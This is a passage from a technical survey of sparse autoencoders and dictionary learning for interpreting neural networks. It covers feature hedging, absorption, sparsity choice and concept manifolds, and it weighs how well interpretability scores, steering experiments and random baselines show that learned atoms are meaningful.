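- Dictionaries of different sizes agreed best when the smaller one had the right size and λ was also right. Wrong dictionaries can differ from each other in many ways, whereas correct ones must share the true features.

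These signs were much less clear in a small language model with 31 million parameters. No inactive atoms appeared even with 102,400 atoms for a layer of 1,024 neurons. The average similarity between dictionaries of different sizes never rose above about 0.4, and no size clearly stood out. The researchers suspected that they had too little data. Their toy problem was also easy, with only two features per dimension.

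Current work mostly avoids estimating F. Gemma Scope 2, for example, offers dictionaries in several sizes and sparsity levels. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders with 8 or 16 times as many atoms as dimensions and 64, 128 or 256 active atoms, then analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. A cut-off like this selects only for good reconstruction.

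### Too few atoms: feature hedging

If m is smaller than F, some features have no atom of their own. Ideally, each atom would still represent only one feature. But Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that squared error is lower when atoms also contain part of a correlated feature that has no atom. They call this feature hedging.

The smallest case has one atom and two features, a parent along (1, 0) and a child along (0, 1) that occurs only with the parent. Suppose the parent occurs alone in 30% of samples and with the child in 10%, always at strength 1, and the other 60% are empty. The atom's coefficient is its dot product with the activation.

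| Atom | Squared error, parent alone | Squared error, both | Average over all samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| (0.957, 0.290) | 0.084 | 0.445 | 0.070 |

The second atom has the lowest average error of any direction, although it reproduces none of the non-empty samples exactly. Squaring makes one large error count more than several small ones, so a small error on the parent is worth accepting to reduce the error on the pair. An L1 penalty hardly changes the best direction, since the atom is active on the same samples either way.

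Chanin and colleagues also trained single-atom autoencoders on two features that can occur separately. When the features were independent, the atom matched the first one, and the constant vector b absorbed the average amount of the second. When they were positively correlated, the atom mixed them under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one. When they were negatively correlated, the atom contained a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty did not remove it. Adding a second atom fixed both correlated cases.

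To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 atoms to a trained autoencoder, then continued training both it and an unextended copy. If an old atom had contained part of a feature that now had its own atom, the old atom should lose that part. They measured how far the old atoms moved along the directions of the new ones and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the effect was much larger for dictionaries of 4,096 atoms or fewer, but still above zero at 65,536.

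In one case, a single added atom came to respond to stylesheet links in web pages. The old atom that lost most of the new atom's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. This example fits the explanation well, but random directions may be too lenient a control for the overall measure, because training probably moves atoms mostly along directions in which the activations vary, and the new atoms lie along those directions too.

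### The wrong sparsity level

A dictionary with enough atoms can still go wrong if too few of them are allowed to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026, *Sparse but Wrong*) tested this with five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of samples, so two were active on average. One feature was correlated with each of the other four. They used BatchTopK autoencoders, which keep the largest coefficients across a batch, so k is an average per sample and can be a fraction.

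At k = 2, the autoencoder learned all five features. At k = 1.8, it moved away from them even though training started from the correct dictionary. The four other atoms each gained part of the shared feature. When the correlations were negative, these atoms gained a negative part, and when there was no correlation, they gained none. By the same process, a language model's atom for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

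The correct dictionary is unstable because it is not even a local minimum of the average error. Suppose that on some samples features i and j are both present, with strengths gᵢ and gⱼ, but k is so small that only atom i can be active. Tilting atom i towards feature j by a small amount ε lets it reproduce a little of feature j, which lowers the squared error on these samples by about 2εgᵢgⱼ. On the samples where the tilt does harm, the error rises only in proportion to ε². A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error.

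The proof omits the constant vector b and predicts positive mixing between any two features that compete in this way. In the experiments, mixing instead followed the correlation, probably because b absorbs each feature's average.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. At k = 18, some atoms were mixtures but many were still correct, whereas at k = 5 every atom was affected. The dictionary trained at k = 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary at the same k. Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity. When k is too low, a wrong dictionary can look better than the true one on such a plot.

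The damage was also hard to undo. Raising k from 2 to 11 during training left many atoms wrong, but lowering it from 20 to 11 recovered the features. This fits Google DeepMind's finding that dictionaries trained to be sparser did worse, even for sparse codes. More sparsity improved recovery in Bal's toy network, but the codes in that network used more atoms than there were features present.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose checking k by averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of atoms, which requires only the dictionary. Atoms that have absorbed part of the same feature point in more similar directions. For example, if two otherwise perpendicular atoms each have a component of 0.3 along a third direction, their similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The researcher trains dictionaries at several values of k and looks for the lowest average.

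In the 50-feature model, the minimum was at k = 11, the true value. With only 25 atoms, it was near 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features, so the best k depends on the number of atoms, m. A low average absolute cosine similarity between atoms does not prove that they are right, because random directions in 2,304 dimensions would average only about 0.017.

On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with 32,768 atoms, the average similarity rose sharply once k fell below about 200. Accuracy on more than 100 sparse probing tasks peaked at about the same k. Higher k values were harder to judge because the curve for one layer of Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore consider the check more reliable for ruling out values that are too low than for finding the best one.

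By one estimate, k should be about 200 to 250 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, but most openly available autoencoders surveyed in the same study had fewer than 100 active atoms. The targets in Gemma Scope 2 are also below this estimate, although the right level may differ between models. A single threshold may not suit every atom. At k = 750, some atoms in Gemma seemed to be active too often and others not often enough. JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a threshold for each atom, did better at high k, and in the toy model they settled near the true sparsity level over a wide range of penalty weights.

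### Too many atoms: splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary reduces hedging but causes other problems. One is feature splitting, in which several atoms for special cases replace the atom for a general property. For example, a small dictionary might have one atom for dogs, while a larger one has separate atoms for different breeds. The new atoms aren't necessarily wrong, since the network may well represent the breeds, but no single atom then shows that the network also represents dogs in general.

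In feature absorption, the general atom remains in the dictionary but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin and colleagues describe an atom that seems to respond to cities in the United States but does not activate for New York or Detroit, where atoms specific to those cities activate instead. Someone who read only the general atom's strongest examples would miss these exceptions.

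The L1 penalty favors this. Suppose again that the parent lies along (1, 0) and the child along (0, 1), and that the child occurs only with the parent. When both have strength 1, the activation is (1, 1).

- Separate atoms for parent and child reproduce it with coefficients of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2λ.
- A merged atom, (1, 1)/√2, reproduces it with a single coefficient of √2, for a penalty of √2λ, or about 1.41λ.

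A dictionary containing the parent atom and the merged atom can therefore reproduce every sample exactly, with the same number of atoms as the true dictionary and a lower penalty. The lower penalty also favored the diagonal atom in the earlier three-atom example. With this dictionary, the parent atom is inactive whenever the child is present. Replacing L1 with a limit on the number of active atoms does not remove the merged atom's advantage, since it represents the parent and child together with one active atom instead of two.

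The incentive to use a merged atom weakens if the child sometimes occurs alone, because the merged atom reproduces it badly. With λ = 0.1 and non-negative coefficients, the true pair of atoms gives a lower objective once the child occurs alone more than about once for every four times it occurs with its parent. If a third atom is available, features that are not in a hierarchy can also be combined. For example, adding a "red triangle" atom to a dictionary that already has atoms for "red" and "triangle" can lower the sparsity penalty by 0.59λ on every red triangle.

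In a sparse autoencoder, absorption mainly changes the encoder. The parent's row of W gains a negative component along the child, which switches the parent atom off, though the atom can still point in the right direction. SAEBench uses this effect to measure absorption on a spelling task. It first finds the atoms that best detect a word's first letter. It then counts the cases where a linear probe on the activation detects the letter, those atoms are inactive, and an atom aligned with the probe is active instead. The measure needs a labelled property and a good probe, so it can't show how common absorption is across a whole dictionary. Hierarchies do seem to be common, though, judging by the category and subcategory pairs that Peng and colleagues found.

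Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by requiring the first few atoms to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. An early atom for "dog" has to fire on every breed, because its group must reconstruct the activation without the later breed atoms. But the early groups are in effect small dictionaries, so they show more hedging.

Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder row and absorption subtracts some, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance them by giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group made the two effects nearly cancel. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them.

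On Gemma-2-2B, a Matryoshka autoencoder with five nested groups, each given about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger group, beat both an ordinary autoencoder and a standard Matryoshka one on sparse probing and feature splitting. It also did better on a test of whether removing a few atoms disables one classifier without harming others. Higher weights on the small groups did better on spurious correlation removal, but Chanin later recommended against using that test.

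### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong atoms

Under the assumptions of their work on partial minima (very rare features and no L1 penalty), Tang and colleagues proved that the reconstruction error is zero if and only if the autoencoder reproduces every feature's direction when that feature occurs alone. This condition does not specify which atoms must reproduce each direction. In their example with four features, the error is almost zero but none of the learned directions matches a feature.

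A smaller example shows how this can happen. Let the features be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the three atoms be (1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each atom and replaces negative values with zero. For (1, 0), the first two atoms get coefficients of 0.707 each, and their weighted sum is exactly (1, 0). For (0, 1), the first and third atoms get the same coefficients, and their weighted sum is exactly (0, 1). This autoencoder reproduces every non-negative combination of the two features, even though every atom is at least 45° away from both.

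The sparsity penalty for a feature that appears alone is 1.41λ with this dictionary but only λ with the true one, and a limit of one active atom would rule the wrong dictionary out. The classical uniqueness theorems also rely on such a limit. The zero-error result is therefore a strong argument against judging a dictionary by reconstruction, but it does not show that the full sparse coding objective has the same flaw.

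Absorption can also arise without a penalty. Tang and colleagues start with an encoder in which one atom responds to every breed of dog. They prove that there is another encoder in which one breed, such as the border collie, has its own atom and the original atom responds only to the other breeds. Combined with their result on partial minima, this means that training can get stuck at such an encoder, as in the two-feature trap described earlier. The theorem does not establish how often this happens.

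Their remedy, feature anchoring, requires some known directions. An extra penalty pulls the first few encoder rows and atoms towards these directions. They tested it on data generated from 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, using autoencoders with 16,000 atoms, and scored only the unanchored features. A feature counted as recovered if its best match had a similarity above 0.95. Each cell gives the result without anchoring, then with it.

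| Autoencoder | Features recovered | Average best similarity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% / 0% | 0.205 / 0.246 |
| JumpReLU | 0% / 0% | 0.237 / 0.333 |
| TopK | 84.9% / 87.6% | 0.983 / 0.986 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% / 89.4% | 0.981 / 0.988 |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% / 87.3% | 0.982 / 0.985 |

Anchoring helped every design, but the choice of design mattered far more. The scores compare true features with the encoder's rows, not with the atoms. Because a good encoder row can point in a different direction from its atom, the scores for ReLU and JumpReLU may understate how good their dictionaries were.

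The gains looked larger on image embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. The average embedding of each ImageNet class stood in for a true feature, and 30 of these averages were anchored. For TopK, the average best similarity rose from 0.517 to 0.851, and the share of features recovered rose from 0% to 24%. Class averages are a doubtful target, though, because they may all share a large common component. If they do, pulling atoms towards 30 of them would also bring those atoms closer to the other averages.

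### Concepts that lie on curves

An atom is a single direction, but some concepts vary continuously or in a cycle. Bhalla and colleagues collected activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for prompts that varied one thing at a time, such as the temperature in "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". Days of the week formed a circle, years a helix and colours a curved surface. When the researchers moved an activation along one of these shapes, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, the probabilities of the related output words changed smoothly. This suggests that the model uses the shapes.

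Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent such a shape. In *capture*, one small group of atoms spans the space containing the shape and is active everywhere on it. In *shattering*, different atoms cover different regions. In *dilution*, many atoms overlap and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

The L1 penalty itself discourages capture. Suppose a concept moves around a circle of radius 1. Four atoms, pointing right, up, left and down, can reproduce every point with non-negative coefficients, but the penalty at a point halfway between two of them is 1.41λ. With eight evenly spaced atoms, the largest penalty is only 1.08λ. Adding more atoms brings it closer to λ, so the penalty favors using a large dictionary to divide the circle into ever smaller pieces.

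In an initial test on mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions, TopK autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active atoms (k = 4). The shapes shattered with fewer active atoms and became diluted with more.

Five types of autoencoder were trained on Llama's activations. For each shape, atoms were then selected one by one according to how much of the remaining variance they explained. The total explained variance kept rising well after the number of atoms passed the number of dimensions the shape occupied, which indicates dilution, meaning that the shape was spread across more atoms than it had dimensions. In the shape for calendar years, some atoms responded to the last digit and so were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

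An atom for a particular day or decade can still be easy to interpret, but the dictionary doesn't show which atoms belong together or in what order. Bhalla and colleagues propose recovering these groups afterwards by fitting an Ising model from physics to data on which atoms are active together. The model gives each pair of atoms a coupling that accounts for how common each atom is and for indirect links through other atoms. Atoms that jointly span a shape have positive couplings, while atoms that cover different parts of it have negative ones because they are rarely active together.

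Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping atoms, using three known shapes with three atoms each. Ising couplings and the conditional probability of being active together separated the shapes most clearly, while cosine similarity between atoms failed. Applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific writing. The comparison involved only nine atoms, and Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping a workaround. They would prefer a method that learns whole shapes from the start.

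### Concepts that spread across neighbouring patches

The objective ignores relations between neighbouring patches of an image, so it can break up a concept that covers several of them. In DINOv2, which produces one activation vector per patch, an atom that mostly responds to grass may be inactive on some patches in the middle of a lawn, where other atoms are active instead. Mencattini and colleagues found that neighbouring patches predict a patch's activation better than randomly chosen patches from the same image do, so the activations contain usable spatial information.

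Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each code into a smooth part and a local part. The loss penalises squared differences between the smooth parts of neighbouring patches, and a corresponding term encourages the local parts to differ. The encoder estimates a patch's smooth part from its neighbours alone. It then subtracts that part's reconstruction and encodes what remains as the local part.

The researchers compared Spatial-SAE with ordinary autoencoders on artificial 16-by-16 grids containing both spread-out and localised concepts. For each design, the table shows how often it did better in 300 matched runs. F1 measures how accurately a code shows which concepts are present.

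| Design | Higher MCC | Higher F1 | Better reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 85.0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

The data had the same division into smooth and local concepts as the model behind Spatial-SAE, but it did not come from that exact model, which makes the test fairer. To separate the effect of the spatial penalty from that of the two-part code, Mencattini and colleagues also trained a two-part version without the penalty. Adding the penalty raised F1 by up to 6.9 percentage points.

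On DINOv2 activations with TopK, Spatial-SAE raised the F1 of the best atom for each labelled object class from 57.5% to 65.4% of the F1 of a linear probe trained on the labels. A measure of whether patches in the same region have similar codes rose from 15.5 to 25.9, but this is weaker evidence because the penalty directly encourages similar codes in neighbouring patches. Spatial-SAE also reconstructed the activations less well than the ordinary autoencoder. The share of variance it explained was 0.11 lower for patterns that change slowly across the image and 0.37 lower for the finest detail.

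## What the atoms represent, and how that is tested

The sparse coding objective does not refer to meaning. Training gives each atom a direction and a coefficient on each input, but researchers still have to work out which property of the input, if any, the atom represents. They read the inputs that activate the atom most strongly, edit those inputs to see what changes the coefficient, have a language model write and test a description, and change the coefficient inside the network to see how the output changes.

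### Word senses in word embeddings

An early application to language used word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) learned a dictionary from 300-dimensional embeddings trained on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

"Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy" proves that, under a simple statistical model of text, the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted average of the vectors its senses would have as separate words. The weights are proportional to how often each sense occurs. If "tie" referred to clothing in 60% of its uses and to a drawn match in the other 40%, its vector would be about 0.6 of the first sense's vector plus 0.4 of the second's. The paper tests this by merging pairs of unrelated words into invented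 words and retraining the embeddings. With ten merged pairs, the predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7.

The average alone does not reveal the senses, because a vector can be split in infinitely many ways. Sparse coding narrows the choice by making words share atoms, so that an atom for clothing has to help reproduce "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie". Arora and colleagues used K-SVD with about 2,000 atoms and at most five per word, and interpreted each atom from the words closest to it. These were some of the closest words for the five atoms of "tie":

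- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, league
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, electrical
- operatic, soprano, baritone

One of the atoms assigned to "tie" relates to opera, which is not a sense of the word. The researchers note that the last one or two atoms for a word are often mistakes. Allowing more than five atoms per word mostly added small coefficients that they could not distinguish from noise. They also discarded about 100 atoms that had no close words or appeared in the codes of very many words.

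They then tested whether the method could pick out the correct senses of 200 ambiguous words. Each question gave a word and 20 candidate senses, some of which belonged to other words. When the method chose four, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, about as well as graduate students who were not native English speakers. This result is only partly due to the atoms. The scoring also used the word's own vector, because a set of only 2,000 atoms was too coarse to separate every sense.

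### Top examples and edited inputs

Inside a language model, a word's vector depends on its context, so researchers interpret an atom from whole passages. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied sparse coding to BERT, a 12-layer language model with d = 768. They used FISTA with non-negative coefficients and chose λ = 0.27 after trying values from 0.03 to 3. To stop common words such as "the" from dominating the dictionary update, they weighted each activation by 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency. All the layers shared one dictionary, which let them follow an atom through the network.

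One atom responded to the word "left". At the input, its strongest examples mixed several senses, but by layer 4 they all used "left" as a form of the verb "leave". Strongest examples show only one end of an atom's range, so Yun and colleagues also tested the atom on the Brown corpus, in which human annotators had labelled each word's part of speech. A classifier used only the atom's coefficient at layer 4 to label each "left" as a verb or not. Its precision, the share of its verb labels that were correct, was 97.2%, and its recall, the share of actual verbs it found, was 95.8%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a copy of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech and 94.1% for a standard tagger. The comparison favours the atom because its classifier handled only one word, but the result shows that a single coefficient can carry nearly all the information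 needed to tell whether "left" is a verb.

Edited inputs can test a description more sharply. Yun and colleagues described another atom as responding to consecutive adjectives, based on examples such as an album review that listed one adjective after another. They then changed that review:

| Change to the sentence | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| none | 9.5 |
| other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| negative adjectives | 8.2 |
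| three of the five adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| neutral adjectives | 6.2 |
| most adjectives replaced with an unknown-word marker | 5.3 |
| an unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

Yun and colleagues take these results as confirmation, but the results also suggest that the description is incomplete. The sentence with only two adjectives left, "thrilling" and "silly", activated the atom more strongly than a full list of mostly neutral adjectives. The atom therefore seems to respond to expressions of opinion as well as to lists. The strongest examples could not have revealed this, because most were reviews that contained both opinions and lists.

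In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) found a similar problem with a published description of a Gemma-2-2B atom, "positive affirmations and encouragement". The atom's coefficient was 99.5 for a sentence about a woman's passion for books, travel and beauty, 77.0 for the same sentence about a man, and 40.75 for a sentence about a man's passion for cars and football. All three sentences are equally encouraging, so the description misses something about gender.

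Some atoms depend on much longer passages. For these, Yun and colleagues repeatedly hid random words and fitted a linear model to estimate how much each word contributed to the atom's coefficient. One atom responded to repetition, whether in a song lyric or a list of airline cabin classes.

### Dictionaries with millions of atoms

In 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to language models in *Sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable features in language models*, and Bricken and colleagues applied them to a one-layer language model. Both groups found atoms that were easier to interpret than neurons. When an atom seemed to represent a definite set of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, Bricken and colleagues could calculate how much more likely those tokens were when the atom was active.

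That calculation is impossible for an abstract property with no list of matching tokens. Templeton and colleagues faced this problem when they trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million atoms on Claude 3 Sonnet. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2%, 35% and 65% of the atoms, respectively, were never active, so the largest dictionary had about 12 million working atoms.

The researchers distinguished a description's specificity, whether the property is present whenever the atom is active, from its sensitivity, whether the atom is active whenever the property is present. To measure specificity, they chose four atoms that were easy to describe and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activating examples for each, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for a clean match. Strong activations matched the descriptions very well, but weak ones less so. An atom for the Golden Gate Bridge,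 for instance, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. Weak activity might reflect the model's uncertainty, a related idea, interference between features or an error by the encoder, and one cannot tell which from the ratings.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because doing so requires an unbiased sample of text that *should* activate the atom. As a basic check, the researchers used the opening sentence of the Golden Gate Bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. The Golden Gate Bridge atom had the highest average activation of any atom in every language tested.

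Researchers also used edited inputs to narrow down a description. One atom was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme code, and on code that divided by zero, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. These results fit the description "errors in code" better than "typing errors".

### Automated descriptions and their scores

Nobody can examine millions of atoms by hand, so researchers use automated interpretability scores. To produce a score, a language model describes an atom and then uses the description to predict which passages activate it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a larger test than SAEBench's, with 100 passages per atom. Half activated the atom at various strengths and half were random passages that did not, so guessing would score about 0.5.

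A vague description can do well on this test. Suppose an atom is active only on discussions of chess openings and its description is "board games". Random passages rarely mention board games, so the description separates them from the active passages almost perfectly, even though it would also fit a passage about backgammon. The test would be stricter if the inactive passages were about closely related subjects.

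The score may also favour atoms that respond to single words. Cunningham and colleagues found that atoms scored higher when their activity was heavy-tailed, meaning that it was usually near zero but occasionally very large. Liu and Han suggest a reason. They measured how many preceding tokens the model needed to see before a direction became active, using directions found by another method, independent component analysis. Directions with heavier tails generally needed fewer tokens, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 across three models. A describer can see a single-word trigger in the examples but can easily miss a pattern that depends on an earlier paragraph. An atom with a low score may therefore have a consistent meaning that is hard to describe from short passages.

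Scores are more useful for comparing units scored by the same procedure. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random atoms from their smallest dictionary with 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus to describe both and predict their activity on new text. The atoms scored significantly higher on average. For 82% of the atoms examined, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the atom above 0.3, so the atoms were not simply copies of neurons.

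### Changing a coefficient inside the network

Activating examples show when an atom is active, but not whether the network uses it. To investigate this, researchers set an atom's coefficient to a chosen value while the network runs and compare the output with the normal one.

Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge atom to ten times its highest observed value, and Claude's answers described Claude as the bridge. When they set the code-error atom to three times its maximum, Claude gave an error message for code that had no error. When they set it to a large negative value, Claude responded to faulty code with the result the code would have produced without the error. A third atom was active on functions that added numbers, including those that did so by calling another function. When the researchers activated it on a function that multiplied 1 by 2, Claude answered 3.

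These results are good evidence for the descriptions, because the researchers wrote the descriptions from examples of when the atoms were active, and the descriptions still predicted the effects in contexts where the atoms were normally inactive.

However, the interventions used coefficients that don't occur naturally. Some were ten times the maximum observed on the data examined, and others were negative, which the encoder can't produce. The results also don't establish that an atom corresponds to exactly one feature. In the parent-and-child example of absorption from the previous section, increasing the merged atom (1, 1)/√2 would add equal amounts of both features, and its effects might still look coherent.

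Evidence from ordinary inputs is therefore also useful. When Claude ran code that performed addition, the addition atom was among the ten atoms with the largest estimated contributions to the output. This suggests that the network also uses that direction without intervention.

### Known features that autoencoders miss

All of these tests can identify meaningful atoms, but they do not show that a dictionary contains the network's own features. To test how well autoencoders recover features, Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from F = 3,200 random directions in d = 100 dimensions, with an average of k = 20 active at once. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity level.

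The test is hard because the number of dimensions available is almost exactly the compressed-sensing estimate of the number needed, k ln(F/k), which is about 101 with the constant dropped. BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders did well in Tang and colleagues' test, but that test was much easier, with only 1,000 features in 768 dimensions.

When all the features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to identify the dictionary. But the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any atom, although its reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance.

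Explaining 67% of the variance is low for this setup, although Korznikov and colleagues describe it as reasonably strong reconstruction. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random atoms typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with a given vector, so subtracting the vector's projection onto that atom removes about 12% of its squared length. If each of 20 such steps removed only 8% of the remaining squared length, less than a fifth would be left. A greedy solver could therefore probably explain about 80% of the variance with atoms unrelated to the data. When a dictionary has 32 times as many atoms as dimensions and uses 20 of them at a time, reconstruction is very weak evidence of whether the atoms are right.

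In a second test, the features varied in frequency from about 3 in a million samples to 6 in a hundred. TopK recovered 43% of them and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all from the most common. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all occurrences, so an autoencoder can miss most of the features and still represent much of each activation.

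TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated. With 100 active atoms, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest atom was 0.825 for TopK and at most 0.5 for the others.

### Random atoms with nearly the same scores

Real activations come without a list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues looked for a lower bound on the usual scores. They trained ordinary autoencoders and three restricted versions on Gemma-2-2B, using 73,728 atoms and 500 million tokens:

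- *Fixed atoms*: the atoms stay at random directions, and only the encoder and the constant terms learn.
- *Restricted atoms*: each atom can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- *Fixed encoder*: the encoder's directions stay random, and only its thresholds and the atoms learn.

The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12, with an average of 160 active atoms. The fixed atoms are random samples from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations. Sparse probing and RAVEL are two of the SAEBench tests described earlier.

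| Measure | Fully trained | Fixed atoms | Restricted atoms | Fixed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.570 | 0.785 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing, one atom | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| Sparse probing, five atoms | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.723 | 0.731 |
| RAVEL | 0.720 | 0.554 | 0.728 | 0.641 |

The average automated interpretability score was 0.90 for the trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one with restricted atoms. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of atoms scored above 0.7.

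Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained autoencoders, so good standard scores don't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. Their conclusion about the scores holds, but "match" is too strong. The baseline with fixed atoms comes closest to the trained autoencoder on probing, and the one with restricted atoms comes closest on RAVEL, but no single baseline is close on every measure. Their statistical tests used three training runs per version across two models and three layers. The fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for one-atom probing, and 20 of 30 for RAVEL.

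RAVEL's scoring makes differences between autoencoders look small. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that changes nothing gets 0 on the first, 1 on the second, and 0.5 overall. In one comparison on Llama-3-8B, an autoencoder with fixed atoms explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on sparse probing, but scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained autoencoder.

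The baselines are also less random than they sound. In the first two, the encoder that produces the coefficients is still trained, and automated interpretability and sparse probing use only those coefficients. The encoder can learn to respond to legal language, for example, even if the corresponding atom points in an arbitrary direction.

Restricted atoms can learn a good deal too. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any atom is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But an atom can be useful without pointing exactly along a feature. A random starting direction in 2,304 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.02. Tilting the atom as far as allowed, about 37°, can raise that similarity to about 0.6. The 37° limit corresponds to a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 between an atom and its starting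 direction. When the researchers raised this minimum to 0.95, the variance explained fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but the one-atom probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the RAVEL score from 0.728 to 0.681.

The fixed encoder is the strictest baseline, because random directions largely determine which inputs activate each atom. Its scores are still well above chance, for two likely reasons. First, the activations are organised by meaning, so the inputs that lie furthest along a random direction may resemble each other. Second, sparse probing picks the best of 73,728 atoms for each concept, and some atoms will fit by luck.

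The scores therefore reflect the structure of the activations, the size of the dictionary and the flexibility of the encoder, as well as the quality of the atoms. High scores are not proof that the atoms are right, nor do the baselines' scores show that trained atoms are arbitrary. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not of sparse autoencoders themselves. But they also call TopK's success on artificial data an artefact of the simplified setup, because restricted versions of TopK did well on Gemma too. This conclusion doesn't follow, since these scores cannot be used to tell whether an autoencoder has recovered the true features.

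### Atoms that recur after retraining

One test is to retrain the dictionary from a different random start and check whether similar atoms reappear. Fixed random atoms would fail this test, because in 2,304 dimensions the closest match to an atom among 73,728 unrelated random atoms has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09. If separately trained dictionaries often contain closely matching atoms, the matches must therefore come from the data or the training method.

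Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts shared roughly 30% of their features. This is far more than chance would produce, but about 70% of the features a researcher might describe in one dictionary would still be missing from another.

Atoms that are missing from another run's dictionary aren't necessarily wrong. If a layer had so many features that a dictionary could hold only a random 30% of them, two perfect dictionaries would share only about 30% of their atoms. In practice, training favours common features, so most of the disagreement probably involves rare ones. Recurrence doesn't prove that an atom is correct either, because the incentives for hedging and absorption are the same in every run.

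Arora, Li and their colleagues found much more agreement between runs on a smaller problem, word embeddings. When they reran K-SVD from different starting points, a large fraction of the atoms had a very close match in the other run. They used this to choose the dictionary size. When they combined two dictionaries of about 2,000 atoms each and merged the duplicates, about 2,000 atoms remained, which suggested that a larger dictionary would find little more.

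### Independent component analysis

Some methods find interpretable directions without an overcomplete dictionary, so comparing them with sparse coding helps show how much the extra atoms contribute. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the activations are as far as possible from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Activations along a direction that mixes many independent features tend to look Gaussian, because they are sums of those features. If a direction isolates one rare feature, the distribution is far from Gaussian, with most values near zero and a few large ones.

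Excess kurtosis measures how heavy these tails are. It is 0 for a Gaussian distribution and about 95 for a feature that is present at a fixed strength in 1% of samples. ICA first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then rotates the axes to make the distribution along each one as non-Gaussian as possible. ICA has no λ to choose, but it can find at most d directions.

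Liu and Han applied ICA to GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using a million activations per layer. The standard algorithm converged on only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. The number rose to 10 when they scaled every activation to length one and accepted a result once 95% of the directions had settled. Cunningham and colleagues had used an off-the-shelf version of ICA as a baseline, so their comparison may have underestimated ICA.

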